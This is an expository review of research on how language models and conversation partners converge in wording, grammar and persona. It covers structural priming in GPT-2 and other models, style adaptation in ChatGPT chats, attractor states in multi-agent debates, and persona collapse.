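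This result does not necessarily refute priming, for two reasons. First, laboratory experiments compare sentences that mean the same thing, such as "he gave the man a book" and "he gave a book to the man". Speakers seldom have such a free choice in everyday conversation, so the structures they have to use could hide a real preference for their partner's structure. Second, adjusting for repeated words may remove some genuine priming, since priming is stronger when the verb is repeated. Neither point makes the result evidence of convergence. Conversation partners may be susceptible to priming and still be less alike in grammar than random pairs.

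Other studies of natural conversation have had mixed results. *Who Accommodates Whom* reviews one that found positive structural priming, the reuse of recent sentence structures, in the Switchboard collection of telephone conversations. It also reviews one in which speakers' choices of words and structures diverged over a conversation even as they understood each other better. In a study of joint problem solving, people similarly aligned less in words and grammar over time but more in meaning.

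One proposed explanation is that conversation combines alignment with complementarity. Partners come to share an understanding of what they are talking about, but each contributes something different. For example, when one person tells a story, the listener needs to respond with short reactions and questions, not another story in the same style.

### Alike in wording, different in role

People can converge without exchanging roles. Brennan and Clark's directors and matchers both said "loafer", but the directors still described the pictures and the matchers arranged them. In the technical-support chats that Blevins analysed, the people asking for help and the people giving it matched each other's function words to about the same degree.

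Even Pickering and Garrod's more ambitious claim, that partners align their understanding of a situation, doesn't require them to want the same thing. This understanding, or situation model, includes people's intentions. The guest and the clerk can both understand that the guest wants a low price and the clerk a high one, and this shared understanding makes it easier to bargain.

Opponents can also use similar grammar. A clerk says, "I can't go below $150," and the guest replies, "I can't go above $130." They used the same structure and nearly the same words, but they are still $20 apart.

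## How language models adapt to a partner's language

Researchers first tested language models with the priming experiments that psychologists had used on people. These tests used isolated sentences and models that are now old, but they show the basic effect without the complications of a conversation.

### Priming between two sentences

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, tested GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and several other small models. One of their examples uses these sentences:

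- **Matching prime:** A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker.
- **Non-matching prime:** A teacher cooked a worker a chicken.
- **Target:** The guest threw the pot to the lady.

The two primes have the same meaning, and neither shares a noun or verb with the target. The model reads one prime followed by the target, and the program adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to the target's words. It then does the same with the other prime. The priming effect is the difference:

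$$\text{PE}=\log P(\text{target}\mid\text{matching prime})-\log P(\text{target}\mid\text{non-matching prime})$$

With natural logarithms, an effect of 0.7 means the target is about twice as probable after the matching prime. Both terms use the same target, so it doesn't matter whether the sentence is unusual in itself.

In the larger GPT-2 models, priming occurred with all four structures tested. For GPT2-large, the matching prime made the target more probable in 65.4% of cases for sentences like the one above, 72.1% for sentences like "threw the lady the pot", 81.0% for passive sentences and 60.5% for active ones. A figure of 50% would mean no tendency either way.

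Priming was stronger when the prime came immediately before the target than when other sentences separated them. It also grew as the number of matching primes rose from one to five. But Sinclair and colleagues compared these longer sequences with a single non-matching prime, so part of the growth may have come from the model adapting to short, artificial sentences.

In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) had early-2023 versions of ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, write the sentences themselves. Each model first completed a sentence such as "The racing driver gave the torn overall...", which almost forces a continuation like "to his mechanic". It then completed "The patient showed...", which allows either structure.

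When ChatGPT had used the structure with "to" in the first sentence, it used that structure again in 71% of second sentences, compared with 58% when it had not. For Vicuna, the figures were 81% and 51%. The models had written the end of the first sentence themselves, so they were partly repeating their own grammar rather than a partner's.

### What models share with people

Repeated words strengthen priming in models as they do in people. Cai and colleagues found a larger effect when both sentences used the verb "showed" than when the first used "gave". *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) found that word overlap was the strongest predictor of priming in GPT2-large and several models with about 7 billion parameters.

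Rarer structures also prime more strongly. Jumelet and colleagues measured how much more probability each model assigned to a verb with one structure than with the other. Primes that used a verb in its less likely structure raised the probability of that structure recurring by more than primes that used the likelier one.

One explanation for this effect in people is that they learn by adjusting their expectations, and adjust them more after an unexpected sentence. The tested models can't learn in quite this way because their weights stay fixed while they process text. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the pattern during training, from text in which human writers had produced it.

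Models are sensitive to grammar, but much of their priming depends on particular words. Sharing words such as "the" and "to" strongly increased priming in the models, whereas experiments with people suggest that human priming doesn't depend on such words. When Jumelet and colleagues used sentences with no words in common, only 26% to 38% of the sentence pairs showed a positive effect for both structures. In the rest, the prime often favoured one structure whether or not the prime itself had that structure.

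### Two GPT-4o agents with different manners

In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) tested whether two agents' grammar becomes more alike over a conversation. They gave 17 GPT-4o agents system prompts that differed only in their description of how to write. One agent wrote poetically, in complex sentences full of imagery, another wrote hesitantly and left its thoughts unfinished, and a third wrote bluntly.

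Each agent talked to every other agent about what makes a day a good day. This produced 136 conversations, of which Kandra and colleagues dropped 12 that ended in repeating patterns. They analysed the other 124 as follows:

1. Discard the middle 2% of each conversation, leaving an early part and a late part.
2. Break every sentence down into grammatical rules. For example, one rule forms a noun phrase from an article, an adjective and a noun.
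3. Take a rule that one agent uses in the late part and check whether its partner used it in the early part.
4. Check whether an agent in an unrelated conversation used the same rule in its early part.
5. Compare how often the two checks succeed, correcting for how common the rule is and how many different rules each speaker used.

The effect was 0.198 in log odds, so the odds of finding a rule of average frequency earlier in the same conversation were about 22% higher than in an unrelated one. When Kandra and colleagues applied the same test to 650 telephone conversations between people, the effect was 0.228, or about 26%.

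Kandra and colleagues therefore describe the models' adaptation as similar in extent to people's. The estimate is imprecise, though. With a standard error of 0.056, the increase could be anywhere from 9% to 36%. The telephone calls also covered different topics, while the agents all discussed the same one, so a shared topic may have raised the human figure more.

Giving every conversation the same topic doesn't remove the problem entirely. One pair of agents might talk mostly about morning routines and another about gratitude, and each subject could favour certain constructions. Kandra and colleagues excluded grammatical structures filled with exactly the same words, but subject matter could still influence the structures that remained.

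### Gradual convergence, or a return to the default style?

To follow the change over time, Kandra and colleagues ran one pair of agents through another 520 conversations and kept 506. One agent wrote in a smooth, reassuring style and the other in an analytical one. The researchers divided the conversations into sections of 200 words and compared how often each agent used each grammatical rule. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

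$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_r P(r)\log\frac{P(r)}{M(r)}+\frac12\sum_r Q(r)\log\frac{Q(r)}{M(r)}$$

where *P*(*r*) and *Q*(*r*) are the two agents' shares for rule *r*, and *M*(*r*) is the average of the two. A divergence of zero means that both agents use every rule equally often.

The divergence fell throughout the conversations, most at the beginning. But this doesn't prove that the agents were adapting to each other. If their opening instructions lost influence, both might return to GPT-4o's usual style and become more alike without adapting to each other.

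A return to a common style is a less likely explanation for the difference from unrelated conversations, because it would make unrelated agents more alike too. Together, the two experiments make it likely that agents adapt somewhat to their partners, but they don't show how much of the gradual change this adaptation accounts for. Pairing the analytical agent with several different partners would help, because if it were adapting, its style late in the conversation would depend on the partner.

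### Models in place of human speakers

*Do language models accommodate their users?* compares models directly with people by having models take over one side of conversations that people wrote. The conversations come from everyday dialogues for English learners, film scripts and radio interviews. The model reads five messages, then writes the sixth in place of the original speaker and every second message after that. The study compares the model's messages with the ones they replace and with random messages from the same collection.

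It tested eight Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, each as a base model and as a version further trained to follow instructions. The table shows results for the largest model in each family on the everyday dialogues. A lower share of new words, a higher function-word score or a higher share of repeated names indicates more similarity to the previous message.

| Writer | Words absent from the previous message | Function-word match | Overlap in names and other proper nouns |
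|---|---|---|---|
| Original human speaker | 75.7% | 0.54 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 67.6% | 0.57 | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 73.0% | 0.53 | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 68.7% | 0.57 | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, tuned | 76.1% | 0.49 | 6.7% |
| Random message | 78.9% | 0.50 | 0.1% |

The base models reused more of the previous message's words than the human speakers did. Tuning reduced this difference but made the models repeat names more often. Larger models tended to copy slightly less on most measures, but the trend was not statistically significant.

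Function-word scores can be high even when a model does not adapt to its partner. They measure how similar the frequencies are, so two messages that contain no quantifiers, such as "some" or "many", count as a match. The largest Llama base model scored well this way because it often left quantifiers out where people used them, whether or not the previous message had contained one.

Tuned models, by contrast, could lose points for saying more. In one dialogue, a shop assistant says where the medicine is. The Gemma base model answers, "Thank you." The tuned version answers, "Great. And how much is a bottle of 200?" The second reply moves the conversation along, but its "And" lowers its style-matching score. Some of the gap between base and tuned models may therefore reflect the length and purpose of their replies rather than how strongly they respond to a partner's style.

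### ChatGPT and its users

Blevins studied conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat, a collection of chats that users agreed to share. She took up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and measured convergence by subtracting a speaker's usual rate of using a feature from their rate after the partner had used it. The features were function words and the 100 most frequent nouns that met her criteria. For comparison, she used everyday English dialogues and technical-support chats between people.

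| English speakers | Nouns | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, toward its users | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users, toward ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| People asking for technical support | 0.104 | 0.022 |
| People giving technical support | 0.103 | 0.020 |

In English, ChatGPT converged about three times as much as its users on nouns and about twice as much on function words. The largest gap among the function words was for negations, where ChatGPT scored 0.213 and its users scored 0.081. ChatGPT also converged more than its users in the other seven languages, which included Russian, Turkish and Chinese.

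Blevins concludes that people adapt to ChatGPT about as much as to another person, while ChatGPT adapts far more. Message length complicates both conclusions, because longer messages are more likely to contain any given feature, and the measure gives low scores for responses to a partner who uses a feature in nearly every message. Her English WildChat data contain about 430 tokens per exchange, compared with about 40 in the technical-support chats, presumably mostly because ChatGPT's answers are long.

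Suppose ChatGPT and its users are each 10 percentage points more likely to use a negation when the other has just used one than when the other hasn't. If 30% of the users' messages and 80% of ChatGPT's contain a negation, ChatGPT scores 0.07 and its users only 0.02. Unequal message lengths could therefore produce part of the gap in function words. They could also hide a stronger response by users, so similar scores don't establish that people treat ChatGPT as they would another person.

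This problem is smaller for nouns, because any given noun is missing from most messages. But a long answer can repeat more of the user's nouns, and some of the repetition comes from the shared topic.

The data also come entirely from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models may behave differently, and Blevins tested no models from other developers.

### How steady copying adds up

Convergence in WildChat did not consistently increase from turn to turn. Blevins tested 32 trends, covering both kinds of speaker, both kinds of feature and all eight languages. Ten were statistically significant, and these included both increases and decreases.

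A steady rate of copying can still make two speakers increasingly alike. Suppose that one agent uses contractions in 80% of its sentences and the other in 20%. Before each message, the agent about to write moves a tenth of the way toward its partner's current rate. If *d*₀ is the original difference and *k* the fraction by which each agent moves, the difference after *n* messages is

$$d_n=d_0(1-k)^n$$

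With *k* = 0.1, the 60-point difference shrinks to 21 points after 10 messages and 7 points after 20, even though neither agent has become more inclined to copy.

These changes accumulate only if each one lasts. If an agent used more contractions in one reply and then returned to its original rate, the measure would still record convergence at every turn, but the two styles would never merge. Language models may tend to keep these changes because their earlier messages stay in the input as further examples of the new style.

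Blevins similarly reconciles her results with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that people talking to GPT-4o became more like it in their use of personal pronouns. Chen and colleagues measured overall similarity to the partner, while Blevins measured the response to each message.

### When sentences do not become equally complex

Speakers can use the same constructions more often without producing equally complex sentences. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured sentence complexity in four ways. These included the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, which increases as phrases contain other phrases, and the average distance between words that depend on each other grammatically.

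Wang and colleagues divided each conversation into eight phases and checked whether the difference between the speakers had shrunk by the last phase. They shuffled the turns many times to see how often this would happen by chance. In German conversations in which one person explained a board game to another, the speakers converged on a combined measure of length and depth in 76% of cases, compared with 48% after shuffling.

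Conversations between people and language models showed no significant convergence on any of the four measures. In the 7,850 English conversations, the combined measure showed convergence in 41% of cases, below the 47% expected by chance. Conversations between people showed no significant convergence when they guided each other along a route on a map, and only weak evidence of it in everyday conversation.

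Wang and colleagues then compared all four measures at once, using a method that detects whether a measure of one speaker's language varies with the same or a different measure of the other's. By this test, people and models became more alike over the eight phases in both English and German. For example, a person's deeper sentences might come to coincide with longer distances between related words in the model's replies. This is a looser kind of similarity than writing equally complex sentences. The German result disappeared when they excluded shorter conversations.

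These results don't contradict Kandra and colleagues' findings, because the two studies measured different things in different kinds of conversation. Two GPT-4o agents with equal roles in a discussion can easily adopt each other's sentence patterns, whereas a user may type a short question and get a detailed explanation. Wang and colleagues also combined many language models in one dataset, so their averages could hide differences between the models.

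### Why models copy

The most likely cause of alignment is in-context copying, a model's tendency to continue patterns in its input. Training on ordinary documents encourages this, because later parts of a document usually resemble earlier ones. For example, a text that begins with short sentences and the word "apartment" is likely to keep using both. *Do language models accommodate their users?* proposes this explanation but doesn't test it.

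The priming results fit this explanation well. GPT-2 has no assistant training, yet the structure of one sentence affects the structure it predicts for the next. Sinclair and colleagues compare a series of matching primes to the examples people put in a prompt to show a model how to do a task. Jumelet and colleagues similarly describe priming as a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without a change to its weights.

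When two agents talk, copying can reinforce itself. If the customer agent picks up the hotel agent's short, cheerful sentences, its reply becomes another example of that style for both agents to continue. People may mimic less as they forget the earlier wording, but the models' input still contains every word of the conversation.

Assistant training may add a second influence by rewarding replies that respond closely to the user. An answer that repeats the name of the user's product is clearly about that product, so raters may prefer it to a vaguer one. The tuned models repeat names more, which fits this idea. They also reuse other words less, which suggests that the same training teaches them to add something new.

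The comparison of base and tuned models therefore shows that assistant training isn't necessary for alignment and doesn't simply increase it. The tuned models went through several stages of training, so the comparison can't show which stage has which effect. Jumelet and colleagues considered their sample of base and tuned models too small to draw conclusions from. G. and Lindsey compared versions of OLMo-3 from successive stages of training, and measuring alignment in those versions would be a better test.

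Language models can also adapt to a partner without copying the partner's words. Cai and colleagues told Vicuna and ChatGPT that their partner was either an American student in New York or a British student in London, then asked for the word that fits a definition, such as that of an apartment or flat. Vicuna gave the American term 88% of the time to the American student and 65% of the time to the British one. The difference was much smaller for ChatGPT, at 93% and 91%. The descriptions of the students didn't contain these words, so the models must have drawn on what they had learned about American and British English.

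### Similar style is not a lost role

None of these studies shows that stylistic alignment causes an agent to lose its role. Kandra and colleagues' agents had different writing styles but the same role in the conversation, so they had no roles to exchange. Their convergence may have weakened the personas they were told to keep. In WildChat, replies that repeat the user's nouns usually still answer the user.

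The turn-replacement study provides some evidence that models can adapt to a partner while keeping the two speakers' styles distinct. On most measures, the first message a model wrote was more similar to the earlier messages of the person it replaced than to those of the other speaker. The same was true of the original human message. The comparison covers only one model message, written after five human ones, so it can't show whether two models would keep their styles distinct over a long conversation.

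Alignment and role loss could still have a common cause. If the recent conversation influences a model more than its system prompt does, the customer agent might copy both the hotel agent's grammar and its job. Some phrases also fit only one role. The customer agent can state a price the way the hotel agent does and still be a customer, but if it copies the promise to welcome somebody to the hotel, it is speaking as the hotel.

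Researchers could test whether similar style contributes to role loss by having the program rewrite each partner's messages in a very different style, without changing their content, before the agent reads them. If echoing became less common, style would be part of the cause. The researchers would then need to find out how, since a distinctive style might reduce copying or make it easier for the agent to tell which messages were its own.

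## How two agents grow alike over a long conversation

When two agents converse, both adapt, and each uses the other's output as evidence of how to continue the conversation. This differs from a language model adapting to a fixed text, where only the model changes, moving toward the text.

### A simple model of mutual feedback

A small calculation shows how far this feedback could bring two agents together. It is an illustration, not a description of how real models work. Suppose that one number describes an agent's style, such as the share of its sentences that contain a contraction. The customer agent starts at *a* and the hotel agent at *b*. Before each message, an agent gives weight *w* to its partner's current style and 1 − *w* to its own starting style. The two styles settle where

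$$x_A=(1-w)\,a+w\,x_B,\qquad x_B=(1-w)\,b+w\,x_A$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives the gap that remains:

$$|x_A-x_B|=\frac{1-w}{1+w}\,|a-b|$$

If the agents start at 80% and 20%, a weight of 0.25 brings them to 68% and 32%, which leaves 60% of the original gap. A weight of 0.5 brings them to 60% and 40%, which leaves a third of it. The gap closes fully only at *w* = 1, when the agents give no weight to their own starting styles.

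The earlier calculation about contractions gave a different result because each agent moved from its current style and nothing pulled it back toward its starting style. In a real conversation, the system prompt should provide some of that pull. With a constant weight of 0.25, the agents get close to their final styles within a few messages. So if two agents are still growing more alike after thirty messages, the weight on their starting styles is probably falling, as it would if the system prompt were losing influence.

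One agent may be more suggestible than the other. If the customer agent gives its partner a weight of 0.5 and the hotel agent gives its partner only 0.1, the customer moves 47% of the way toward the hotel's starting style, while the hotel moves 5% of the way toward the customer's. The gap between their styles shrinks by about half, almost entirely because the customer changes.

Averaging can't explain how two copies of a model with the same starting style could change, since each would receive only its own style from the other. Their styles could shift together if each copy returned a slightly stronger version of what it received. With *w* = 0.5 and a 20% exaggeration, both styles would settle at 25% above their starting strength.

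### Where copies of the same model end up

Copies of the same model do shift over a conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics, including school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns. The system prompt placed both agents in an online discussion forum and told one that it "intrinsically" believed a statement in favour and the other that it believed a statement against. Each debate started with a neutral message.

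In self-play, the conversations began in much the same way whichever model was speaking, then moved toward different endpoints. Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly commented on the conversation itself. GPT-4o mini turned to praising its partner's commitment, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano to emphatic slogans. (The spiritual language that Anthropic reported in conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 is another known endpoint of self-play.)

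Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like basins, by analogy with the states that physical systems tend to settle into. To locate the basins, they converted each message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. A model's endpoint on a topic is the embedding of its final message.

Two checks suggest that the endpoints depend on the model. The trajectories still separated when both agents had the neutral role of discussant, and repeated runs with selected models ended in comparable regions. A third check is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints, and the scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. But that average already includes the spread of both sets, so the score can't fall below 1, and a value above 1 doesn't show that the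 sets are separate.

In the study's figures, Nemotron's average endpoint was closer to Gemini Flash's average endpoint than to a typical Nemotron endpoint. Grouping the endpoints by model in a two-dimensional projection gave a silhouette score of 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher values mean more distinct groups. Grouping them by topic gave −0.03. Each model therefore has a characteristic region of endpoints, but these regions are broad and overlap.

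### Contraction, pull and dominance

Ko and Geiping then paired different models and compared the results with self-play. For one topic, let *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ be the endpoints that models *A* and *B* reach in self-play. Let *m*ₐ and *m*ᵦ be their endpoints when they debate each other. Contraction is the fraction by which the distance between the two models shrinks:

$$C=1-\frac{\lVert m_A-m_B\rVert}{\lVert s_A-s_B\rVert}$$

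The pull on *A* is how far it moves along the straight line from its own self-play endpoint to its partner's:

$$\alpha_A=\frac{(m_A-s_A)\cdot(s_B-s_A)}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert^2}$$

A pull of 0 means that *A* has not moved along that line, and a pull of 1 means that it has moved the whole distance. The dominance of *A* over *B* is α_*B* − α_*A*, which is positive when *B* moves further toward *A* than *A* moves toward *B*.

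Mean contraction across 17 pairings was 23.6%, with a range from −1.3% to 68.0%. The table includes both extremes.

| Pair | Contraction | Model that moved further toward its partner | Difference in pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano | 68.0% | GPT-4.1 nano | 0.364 |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash | 52.7% | Gemini Flash | 0.245 |
| Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku | 36.6% | Gemini Flash | 0.484 |
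| GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku | 32.2% | GPT-4o mini | 0.507 |
| Qwen 3.5 and Claude Haiku | 26.9% | neither clearly | 0.042 |
| Nemotron and Claude Haiku | 4.0% | Nemotron | 0.538 |
| Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash | −1.3% | Grok 4.1 | 0.332 |

Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.266, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.665. Ko and Geiping conclude that Haiku resists its partners and draws them toward itself, while GPT-4.1 nano is easily moved. But GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner in the reported pairings, another OpenAI model, so its score may reflect that pairing as much as the model itself.

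Zero is also a poor baseline for pull. Any endpoint equally far from the two self-play endpoints has a pull of 0.5, whatever the message contains. Even an agent that ignored its partner would tend to have a positive pull, because its self-play endpoint on a topic depends partly on chance. This effect is larger for models whose endpoints vary more, and GPT-4.1 nano and Nemotron varied most among the seven models in the mixed debates.

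But it doesn't explain Haiku's result. Haiku's endpoints varied about four times as much as Gemini Flash's, so chance alone should have given Haiku the higher pull. Its pull was only half as high, which makes its resistance more credible.

The direction of influence is less certain for some other pairs. When Ko and Geiping averaged each model's endpoints across topics before doing the calculation, mean contraction rose to 44.0% and the apparent dominant model changed in 7 of the 17 pairings. They prefer comparing within each topic because averaging first hides differences between individual debates.

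### Why a single line is not enough

In the feedback model, agents can move only toward or away from each other. Ko and Geiping measured how far they also moved sideways, as a fraction of the distance between the self-play endpoints:

$$\delta_A^{\perp}=\frac{\lVert (m_A-s_A)-\alpha_A(s_B-s_A)\rVert}{\lVert s_B-s_A\rVert}$$

Suppose two self-play endpoints are 10 units apart. If an agent ends 3 units along the line between them and 4 units to the side, its pull is 0.3 and its off-axis movement is 0.4. The observed off-axis movement averaged 0.817, so agents typically ended far from the line.

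The table shows that Nemotron moved much further toward Claude Haiku than Haiku moved toward Nemotron, yet the distance between them shrank by only 4%. If all movement had been along the line between the two agents, the contraction would equal the sum of the two pulls. That sum averages about 0.9 across the pairings, so the gaps would have almost closed.

Most of the off-axis movement could be ordinary variation between conversations rather than a new way of talking that each pair invented. To estimate how much would occur without a different partner, Ko and Geiping replaced an agent's endpoint with one from its self-play on another topic. This gave an average of 0.752, only slightly below the observed 0.817.

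Partners also seem to have moved sideways in partly the same direction. Based on the averages, unrelated sideways movements would have left them farther apart than in self-play. A likely reason for the shared direction is that their last messages belong to the same conversation and share its subject.

This matters for contraction too. It compares two messages from one conversation with two from separate conversations, so a shared subject could produce a positive score by itself, as with other measures of alignment. A better comparison would use *A*'s last message from one debate with *B* and *B*'s last message from another debate with *A* on the same topic. If those messages were also closer to each other than the self-play endpoints are, the shared subject would be a less likely explanation.

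### Habits that pass between models

Embeddings show that an agent's messages have changed, but not which habit changed. Ko and Geiping therefore had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each message for traits such as agreement, flattery and commentary on the conversation. They defined the transfer of a trait from *A* to *B* as

$$\tau_{B\leftarrow A}=\bar f_{B\text{ with }A}-\bar f_{B\text{ with itself}}$$

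where the two terms are *B*'s average scores for the trait. This measure takes account of the fact that a model may flatter its partner a good deal even when it talks to a copy of itself.

Claude Haiku's average score for commentary on the conversation was 0.33 in self-play, well above the next model's 0.12. When other models debated Haiku, their scores rose by an average of 0.15. Flattery also spread between models. Partners' flattery scores rose by 0.12 in debates with Gemini Flash Lite, 0.10 with Qwen 3.5 and 0.08 with GPT-4o mini, but fell slightly in debates with Haiku, Grok and Nemotron.

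In a debate about banning cell phones, Haiku asked whether the agents had tested their consensus or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight" and began discussing the conversation too. It may have been picking up a habit, but it was also answering Haiku's question, which was hard to do without discussing the conversation.

Formatting provides better evidence of copying, because replying to a message in boldface doesn't require using boldface. In one pairing that Ko and Geiping plot, Haiku's partner used more boldface than it did in self-play. They also found that Qwen made Gemini more appreciative, the reverse of the usual direction of influence for Gemini and praise. A model that resists its partner in one habit may follow it in another. Similar habits did not reliably bring the agents' stated positions closer together.

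Luo and Laban found another kind of uneven influence in conversations between clients and responders. They measured how tightly conversations by the same client persona grouped together, using only the client's words. The responder's model affected this grouping more than the client's own model did, so the partner's model can partly determine how consistently an agent expresses its persona.

### When assigned personalities converge

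The debaters had positions but no assigned personalities, so their convergence shows little about whether two personas merge. *LLM Agents in Interaction* (Frisch and Giulianelli, 2024) was an early study that tested this, using GPT-3.5. One prompt described a "creative" character as extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and the other described an "analytical" character with the opposite traits.

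Each agent completed a personality questionnaire, wrote a personal story of about 800 words and took the questionnaire again. In the interactive version, the agent read a story by an agent of the other personality type before writing its own. Frisch and Giulianelli counted words in 62 categories, such as pronouns and positive emotions, and trained a simple classifier to identify each agent's personality from the counts.

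The classifier was right 98.5% of the time for stories written alone, but only 66.15% after interaction. The creative agents changed more, using more of the words for sadness and other negative emotions that had been typical of the analytical agents' stories.

After writing a story alone, the analytical agents gave questionnaire answers closer to those of the creative agents. After reading a creative agent's story, their answers shifted in the same direction, but less. Without the solo version for comparison, this second shift would have looked like influence from the partner. Frisch and Giulianelli instead interpret it as inconsistency in the persona.

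The change in word use is better evidence of influence, since it was much larger after an agent read a partner's story. Some of the change may still come from the story's subject, because an agent that has just read a sad story may well write a sad one without changing its character. Having another group of agents read stories by their own type would show how much of the change comes from reading any story. The interaction was also only one step long and ran in one direction, so neither agent could respond to a change in the other.

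In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) gave two agents high or low levels of each of five personality traits and had them converse back and forth about ethical, social and political topics. Each pairing matched GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B or a DeepSeek model. Five judge models, prompted as if people had written the messages, then inferred each speaker's traits from them.

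Bhandari and colleagues report that how well the agents maintained their traits varied considerably with the combination of models and the setting. This fits the idea that a persona's stability depends on the partner, but the judges' mistakes don't establish that two personas merged. An agent may never have expressed its assigned trait, or the topic may have given it no occasion to. Judging the early and late messages separately would help, because merging should make the two speakers harder to distinguish as the conversation goes on.

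### Groups that settle on the same words

In groups, each agent receives evidence from several partners, who may already agree with one another. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer, 2025) simulated 7,500 discussions among two, three or five different models. Each group produced short thematic labels for an online comment. The models first wrote labels independently, then revised them over one to five rounds while reading one-sentence summaries of earlier messages.

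Overlap in wording increased most in the larger groups. Averaged over the study's five prompts, the final overlap score for groups of five rose from 0.46 with one round of discussion to 0.53 with five rounds. For groups of three, it rose from 0.54 to 0.60. For pairs, it barely changed, from 0.53 to 0.54.

Parfenova and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the labels, roughly the number of independent ways they vary. It fell from 7.94 to 0.64 in groups of three and from 7.66 to 0.42 in groups of five, but only from 13.55 to 13.11 in pairs. A dimension below 1 is hard to interpret for labels that describe hundreds of different comments. Many nearly identical labels may have distorted the estimate.

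The groups sometimes lost useful distinctions when they reached agreement. For one comment, the initial labels included "Criticizing Enabling Culture", "Misguided Compassion" and one that specifically mentioned blaming policy, but all five models ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". In another discussion, the group settled on "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media" without losing the main idea.

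The models had no personas to lose, and agreeing on a label is a sensible result of a joint labelling task. The study also describes no comparison in which each model revised its label alone for the same number of rounds, so some of the convergence could come from repeated revision. In the second example, some agreement existed before the discussion began, because two of the five models had independently proposed "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes".

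### Personas that are alike before they talk

Different personas can produce similar behaviour even when the agents never interact. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call this persona collapse. They gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes, including age, country, politics and hobbies. Working alone, each persona answered a 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 ethical scenarios and introduced itself.

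Xiao and colleagues compared the questionnaire results with those of 2,058 people in three ways:

- *Coverage* is the share of people whose neighbourhood in the space of possible answers contains at least one simulated persona. A person's neighbourhood extends to a fixed number of the most similar other people.
- *Uniformity* measures whether the personas are evenly scattered or form clumps. A score near 0.5 means random scatter, and a score near 1 means strong clumping.
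- *Complexity* estimates how many independent dimensions of variation exist around each persona.

The three measures can give very different impressions of the same population:

| Population | Coverage | Uniformity score | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
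| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

Qwen3-4B covered most of the human range but varied in only about half as many dimensions. CoSER-Llama-8B, a Llama model further trained on literary characters, gave the middle answer 83.7% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her varied widely, but mostly outside the human range, and its introductions for the same persona differed almost as much as those for different personas.

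When Xiao and colleagues added personas, increasing the population from 50 to 1,100, the models' coverage and complexity improved little. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports that agents collapse to a common default answer even without interacting, and recommends modelling the whole distribution of answers directly.

Making models follow their personas more closely isn't enough either. In the questionnaire study, the models that most reliably gave high scores to "high" personas and low scores to "low" ones also exaggerated the difference. For Qwen3-32B, the two groups' averages were 13.7 standard deviations apart. Xiao and colleagues compare this with ordinary differences between groups of people, which are usually 0.1 to 0.5. That comparison is rather harsh, because the personas were grouped by the trait itself. The top and bottom thirds of a normally distributed trait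 would already be about 4 standard deviations apart, but 13.7 is still a large exaggeration.

Two agents can sound alike at the end of a conversation without having influenced each other. They may have started with nearly the same manner, or they may have started as caricatures and drifted a long way back toward a common default as their persona prompts lost influence.

The results come mostly from open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the study didn't include GPT, Claude or Gemini. The people were all from the United States, while the personas came from many countries. Collapse also depended on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the least varied personality answers but the most complex moral judgements, so a buyer and seller that differ on a questionnaire may still bargain similarly.

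### Separating influence from initial similarity

No single comparison can rule out all the other reasons why two agents might sound alike. Each of the following controls deals with a different one:

| Control | Other explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Measure both agents before their first exchange | They were already alike |
| Have each agent do the same task alone | The task changed them, or their personas faded |
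| Have each agent talk to a copy of itself | Each model tends toward its own endpoint |
| Compare messages from separate conversations on the same topic | The subject made them alike |
| Give the same agent several different partners | It would have changed in the same way with anyone |

Frisch and Giulianelli used the first two controls, and Ko and Geiping used self-play and several partners. Kandra and colleagues used a version of the fourth control when they compared their results with unrelated conversations. A study of persona merging would need to combine these controls and run for enough turns for feedback to develop.

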